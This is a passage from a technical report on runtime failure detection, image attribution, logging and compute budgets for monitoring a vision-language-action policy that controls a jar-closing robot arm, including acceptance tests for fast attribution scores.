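A spot check with real masks takes less time. The monitor blurs all the cells that the gate rates as unimportant and reruns the policy once, which takes 79 ms and tests those cells together. If the action changes much more than it does in the same check on familiar scenes, the gate has missed something important. A second run that blurs only the top cells tests whether they affect the action. Both runs would fit into the 290 ms available for changing the next plan, but even one is too long for the 40 ms available for a veto. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that $\pi_{0.5}$ can work without three quarters of its patches if the right ones remain, but blurring patches is different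 from removing them and would need its own test.

Spot checks can also run offline. The arm makes 9,000 plans per hour, and computing full ISS maps for a random 1% of them takes about eight minutes. The sample has to be random, because checking only the plans that raised an alarm would never reveal the reflections that the gate missed.

A novelty alarm compares the current activations with those from the gate's training set and discards the map if it finds nothing similar. Comparing one averaged token with 10,000 stored ones takes well under a millisecond. If the engineer sets the threshold so that 1% of familiar plans exceed it, the alarm discards a good map about every 40 seconds, which is tolerable. The bigger drawback is that the monitor has no map in unfamiliar scenes and must fall back on slower methods. A small reflection may barely change an average over the whole picture, so the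 alarm should compare activations cell by cell.

Training on a wider range of pictures would make such cases less common. Masking doesn't require a correct answer, so an engineer can use it to label failed attempts, or logged pictures with added reflections and clutter. Labeling 2,000 pictures takes 2.9 hours at 100 masks each. The method in *ActGaze* could not use failed attempts this way because it needs a demonstrated action for every picture.

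Every policy update calls for another round of labelling, because the policy's activations may shift enough to make the old gate's scores meaningless even if the arm behaves much as before. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ in about two hours. Labelling 10,000 states would take 14.4 hours, about seven times as long, or 1.6 hours with ten masks per state. An engineer could first test the old gate on 200 freshly labelled states, which takes 17 minutes, and keep it switched off until it passes.

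## Dividing the work between the running robot and offline analysis

None of the fast attribution scores is reliable enough to explain every plan of the jar-closing arm, and full masking takes too long to run while the arm is moving. But most plans don't need an explanation, so an engineer can run a very fast failure detector on every plan, start an attribution only after an alarm, and leave full masking for offline analysis of the logs.

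### A detector on every policy run

A detector adds very little delay if it reads the activations that the policy computes anyway. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ to estimate how much of a task remains. In a successful demonstration that lasts $T$ steps, they label step $t$ with

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They average one layer's activations over all tokens and fit a weighted sum of the resulting 2,000 or so numbers to this label. During operation, the alarm score is the gap between the estimate $\hat\zeta$ and the usual schedule:

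$$s = \hat\zeta - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right),$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful attempt. If closing the jar usually takes ten seconds, half the task should remain after five. An estimate of 0.8 at that point gives a score of 0.3, and the alarm goes off if this exceeds the threshold.

The table compares the probe with other detectors on 600 simulated episodes, half of them failures. Accuracy is the probability that a failure gets a higher alarm score than a success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The "episode" column compares whole episodes by their highest score, and the "moment" column compares single time steps.

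| Detector | Reads | Trained on failures from these tasks | Time per check | Episode | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.788 |
| SAFE-MLP | Activations | Yes | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Activations | Yes | 0.18 ms | 0.923 | 0.851 |
| Robometer, as supplied | Video | No | 550 ms | 0.779 | 0.666 |
| Robometer, retrained | Video | Yes | 550 ms | 0.922 | 0.830 |

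SAFE is a small classifier trained on both failed and successful episodes. Its MLP version processes each moment separately, while its LSTM version also uses earlier ones. Robometer is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video. Each check takes 550 ms, so it can't keep up with a policy that replans every 400 ms.

The difference between 0.026 and 0.12 ms has no practical effect on this arm, so the choice between the probe and SAFE depends mainly on whether the engineer has recordings of failures. The probe's episode score may also depend partly on elapsed time, because once an attempt runs longer than $\mu_T$, the schedule drops below zero and the alarm score keeps rising even if the estimate stays the same.

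Many of the alarms came late. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful episodes triggered an alarm, the probe had caught 19% of the failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. Even an alarm that comes too late to save the jar marks the episode for offline analysis.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their probe had the highest average moment score of the methods they tested on a real Franka arm, 0.78 over six tasks. However, the six task scores they list for the probe average 0.72, while those for FAIL-Detect, another detector that reads activations, average 0.76. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, where it scored 0.26, well below chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that spilled beans take up too little of the picture to change the activations much.

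### Naming the type of failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a grasping failure, a placement failure or a lack of progress. Its 6.6-million-parameter network takes the sequence of activations as input. For failed episodes, training uses only the steps before the failure, because later steps show what a failed attempt looks like, not what leads to one. One check takes 0.12 ms on a graphics processor. The simulated robot in the timing test runs eight commands per plan at 20 Hz, the same as the jar-closing arm.

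Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They score each detector from 0 to 100 by its early detections at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and SAFE-LSTM 30.1. On a real robot with unfamiliar tasks, they scored almost the same, 25.8 and 25.1.

The predicted type is only a rough hint. If all ten types occur and count equally, always guessing the most common one gives an average accuracy of 10%. VLA-TuG improved on this baseline by up to 149% on familiar simulated tasks and 79% on new ones, which would mean accuracies of about 25% and 18%. On new tasks with the real robot, it improved on the baseline by 8%. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the three most likely types and preparing for the riskiest of them.

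An operator can learn from these detectors that the attempt is behind schedule or that a grasp is likely to fail. The detectors don't show which image region drove the action, so the operator still needs an attribution to determine whether the problem is a lid that is hard to grip or a misleading reflection.

### How many alarms are real

A detector can separate failures from successes very well and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a detector on OpenVLA's activations while a black rectangle covered part of the picture. Within failed episodes, it ranked the steps shortly before the failure above earlier ones with an accuracy of 0.972. But it averaged 3.32 warnings per episode when nothing covered the picture. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of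 100 undisturbed episodes.

They set the threshold so that 5% of individual steps exceeded it, which explains much of this. If each of the jar-closing arm's plans had an independent 5% chance of exceeding a threshold, a ten-second attempt with 25 plans would have a 72% chance ($1 - 0.95^{25}$) of at least one false alarm. The engineer should instead take the highest score from each successful episode and choose a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed.

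The number of real alarms also depends on how often the robot fails. If a share $f$ of attempts fail, and the detector raises an alarm in a share $d$ of the failures and a share $a$ of the successes, the proportion of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{f d}{f d + (1-f)\,a}.$$

Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to convert error rates into a figure an operator can interpret, the share of alarms that are real. The jar-closing arm fails in 13% of attempts. In simulation, the progress probe detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. At those rates, about 66% of alarms would be real. If a better policy failed in only 2% of attempts, 21% of the same detector's alarms would be real, so the engineer has to recalculate this share after every improvement to the policy.

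VLA-TuG's threshold has to meet one target for false alarms and another for early detection, with 90% confidence. If the calibration data can't support both, the method returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the targets. The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the calibration data. On new tasks, the threshold met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of the runs that had one.

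### Attribution after an alarm

When the alarm goes off, the gripper may already be beside the jar because of a plan made a second earlier. The latest picture may therefore be the wrong one to analyse, so the monitor should keep the inputs of the last 25 or so plans in memory.

The detector's score can help to choose which plans to analyse. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for $\pi_{0.5}$ and two other policies using only the outcome of each episode. They treated the sharpest rise in the failure score as the start of the failure, and found that it was close to the start marked by people. A monitor could analyse the plan at that point and the one before it. Because the rise shows when the failure starts but not where in the image to look, it can guide the masking but not replace it.

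For the jar-closing arm, the sequence could be:

1. The detector raises an alarm, and the arm slows down, holds its position or moves to a safe place.
2. The monitor loads the saved inputs from the start of the failure, including the random noise.
3. It hides six objects one at a time, which takes about 0.3 seconds if the object outlines are ready.
4. If no object stands out, it runs ISS with 100 masks, which takes 5.2 seconds.
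5. Depending on the result, the arm tries again or calls an operator.

The attribution should use the policy's own processor only after the arm has stopped, because running it earlier could delay the robot's actions. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) measured the effect of such delays on a simulated robot. With the camera in its usual place, a delay of 400 ms lowered the success rate from 97% to 92% and raised the rate of safety violations, such as knocking over the wrong object, from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera moved by 60 degrees, the delay and the unfamiliar view together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, even at 200 ms. An attribution that slows the policy down is therefore most dangerous in the unfamiliar scenes that set off alarms.

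The pauses also slow the work. At the rates above, 100 ten-second attempts would produce about 13 alarms, four of them false. If each alarm stopped the arm for 5.2 seconds, the work would take about 7% longer.

The benefit depends on how good the diagnosis is. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* describes a system in which a vision-language model finds where an attempt went wrong, takes the robot back to an earlier step and corrects the error. With human experts in place of the model, the system improved success rates by 13% on the LIBERO tasks and 35% on real robots. These gains are an upper limit for an automatic version, and the models tested so far are unreliable at recovery.

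### Keeping a safe option open

A robot arm above a jar can safely hold still while a slow computation finishes, but a drone has to keep flying. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor designed for this case. A detector on a small onboard computer compares a numerical summary of the scene with stored summaries of normal operation 20 times per second. If no stored summary is similar enough, a large language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and selects one of several prepared responses.

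The flight controller makes the wait safe by choosing only movements that keep the prepared responses, such as landing in a field, available for $K$ control steps, the longest that Sinha and colleagues assume the answer will take. For an ISS diagnosis at 20 Hz, $K$ would have to be at least 104.

The robot can also shorten the wait by doing slow work before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model looks for safe places during normal operation, such as empty flat roofs for a drone, and stores their coordinates. The model also lists likely dangers in advance. After an alarm, the robot only has to plan a path to one of the stored places. The jar-closing arm's monitor could similarly save object outlines with every plan, so that masking can start at once.

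*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets a fixed order for the robot's responses. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to reverse to the last state that allowed an acceptable action, then to replan from a larger set of candidates. If all of these fail, it asks a person to take over and saves its recent observations for offline analysis. The paper also recommends that developers publish how often the robot uses each response, because a robot that stops all the time isn't useful, even if it is safe.

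The Sentinel monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also combines a fast check with a slow one, but the slow check runs without needing an alarm to trigger it. The fast check compares successive action chunks to catch erratic behaviour, which calls for a quick stop. For the jar-closing arm, it would compare the last eight commands of one chunk with the first eight of the next. The slow check uses a video model to catch a robot that is stuck or steadily doing the wrong thing. The model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable when the robot is only stuck.

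When a real robot failed ten times to push a chair under a table, the fast check detected eight of the failures, the video model detected nine, and the two together detected all ten. Together they also raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. In simulated tasks where most failures were calm, the fast check found only 44% of them, while the combination found 93%. An engineer who starts attribution only after an alarm from the fast check would also miss many calm failures and would have to find them in the logs.

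### Logging enough to replay a decision

Offline masking needs more than a video of the failure. To rerun the policy's decision exactly, the engineer should log the following for every plan:

- the three camera pictures as the policy received them, after cropping and resizing
- the joint readings and the instruction
- the random noise from which the action generator started
- the model version, with its numerical precision and number of refinement rounds
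- the resulting action chunk, and which of its commands the arm executed
- the time of each picture and command, the detector's score and any fallback response

Logging the action chunk lets the engineer check the replay before masking anything. The offline computer reruns the original pictures with the logged noise and compares the result with the logged chunk. Small rounding differences are normal, since graphics processors can add numbers in a different order when they handle several pictures at once. If the difference is as large as the changes that masks usually cause, something is missing from the log, and the attribution would explain a different decision from the one the robot made.

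Strong image compression can cause such a difference, because it removes detail that was in the policy's input. At 224 by 224 pixels, the three images for each plan take up about 0.45 MB uncompressed. The arm makes 9,000 plans per hour, so the log grows by about 4 GB per hour, which lossless compression would reduce. The noise adds at most a few kilobytes per plan. Storing the noise itself is safer than storing the random number generator's seed, because a software update can change the numbers that a seed produces.

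Attribution doesn't need the pictures the cameras take between plans, but they may show someone knocking the jar aside. Compressed video is good enough to show that.

### Budgets for one episode and for a fleet

A ten-second attempt at the jar contains 25 plans, and analysing it with 100 masks per plan takes about 130 seconds. An investigator can easily wait that long for one incident, and could use 1,000 masks per plan, which would take 22 minutes.

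A fleet is a different matter. Twenty robots that make 2.5 plans per second each produce 50 plans per second. Analysing every one of them would keep

$$50 \times 5.18 \approx 259$$

processors busy for as long as the robots work. If the robots work eight hours a day and the processors run around the clock, 87 are enough, but that is still more than four per robot.

The engineer therefore has to choose which plans to analyse. The table assumes that all twenty robots close jars without a break, take ten seconds per attempt, and fail 13% of the time.

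| Plans to analyse | ISS maps per second | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 50 | 259 |
| All plans from failed attempts | 6.5 | 34 |
| Five plans around the start of each failure | 1.3 | 7 |
| A random 1% of all plans | 0.5 | 3 |

The analyses in the last two rows together need about ten processors. Analyzing the plans around failures helps to explain incidents. The random sample shows what the policy normally relies on, which the engineer needs for comparison. If the policy also relies on the reflection in most successful attempts, the reflection alone doesn't explain the failure. The sample can also reveal a growing dependence on the background before it causes any failures.

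### Recording duties in EU law

Manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union may also have a legal duty to keep records. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive.

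In 2026, this regulation became more important for robots that use AI. That July, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends several laws to simplify the rules on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the new regulation moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. In principle, a manufacturer then needs only one conformity assessment, under machinery law.

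The manufacturer of the jar-closing arm should therefore check section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, on control systems, for recording duties. It should compare the section's wording and retention periods with the planned log, and find out whether they cover the monitor as well as the policy, because a log that is good enough for replaying decisions may not meet a legal duty.

### An acceptance test for fast scores

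The offline computers can also test whether a gradient, a set of random probes or a learned gate is good enough to use on the robot. For reference scores, the engineer computes ISS with 1,000 masks for 200 plans from familiar scenes and 200 from unfamiliar ones, which takes just under six hours on one processor. Zhang and colleagues caution that attribution scores are approximate and don't certify that a policy's reasoning is correct. So the test can show whether a fast score is a good substitute for masking, but not whether the policy is safe. The pass marks below are starting points, and the right values depend on what the score will trigger.

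**Rank agreement.** The engineer ranks the 49 cells of each picture by both scores and calculates Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a cell's two ranks and $n = 49$. A value of 1 means the same order. This number can hide a serious mistake. If the fast score puts the most important cell last and keeps all the others in the right order, $\rho$ is still 0.88. The engineer should therefore also count how many of the reference's top five cells appear in the fast score's top five, and require at least four on average. To see how much agreement is possible at all, the engineer can split the 1,000 masks into two halves and compare their maps with each other. A fast score fails if it often misses the top cells, or if it agrees with the reference no better than a fixed map that always marks the lid and the gripper.

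**Hiding the top regions.** Next, the engineer blurs the five cells that the fast score ranks highest, reruns the policy with the same noise and measures how far the action moves. The same measurement for the reference's top five cells and for five random cells gives a scale:

$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fast}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{ISS}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change over all plans. A value of 1 means that the fast score finds cells as influential as those found by ISS, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A reasonable minimum is 0.8. A failing score may produce a neat map centred on the jar while the action hardly changes when those cells disappear. This test takes only a few minutes and is fairer to the fast score than rank agreement, because $r$ can exceed 1 if the fast score finds more influential cells than ISS does.

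**Unfamiliar scenes.** The engineer repeats both tests on the 200 unfamiliar plans and keeps the results separate, since good results on familiar scenes can hide poor results on unfamiliar ones. When Mahato and Ren applied their detector to shifted pictures instead of partly covered ones, its accuracy fell from 0.972 to 0.689. Zhang and colleagues' tasks suit a graded test. Thirteen resemble the training tasks, and the policy succeeded in 29% of trials on them. Ten others share no objects or actions with the training tasks, and the policy succeeded in 17% of those trials. The engineer should also add reflections to some pictures and keep those where masking confirms that the reflection changes the action. The score fails if its map still shows the lid as the main influence when the reference shows that it is the reflection. A score that fails only on unfamiliar scenes may still be usable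 on familiar ones if a separate check switches it off elsewhere.

A score's slowest run, out of several hundred on the robot with the policy running, has to meet the time limit for the intended use, such as 290 ms for changing the next plan. A score that averages 150 ms fails if one run in 300 takes 600 ms. A score also fails if the policy runs more slowly while the monitor is working, even if every score arrives on time. In either case, the engineer can still use the score after the arm has stopped, or offline.

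**False alarms.** If the score will trigger a response, for example when too much of it falls on irrelevant regions, the engineer sets the threshold on one group of successful attempts and counts the alarms in another. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 successful attempts, and more if any of them raises an alarm. The score fails if it raises alarms in many successful attempts, or if a threshold high enough to prevent them misses most of the attempts in which a reflection misled the arm. The engineer should convert the rate into alarms per hour before accepting it. The jar-closing arm could make 360 attempts per hour, about 313 of them successful, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would stop it unnecessarily about 16 times an hour.
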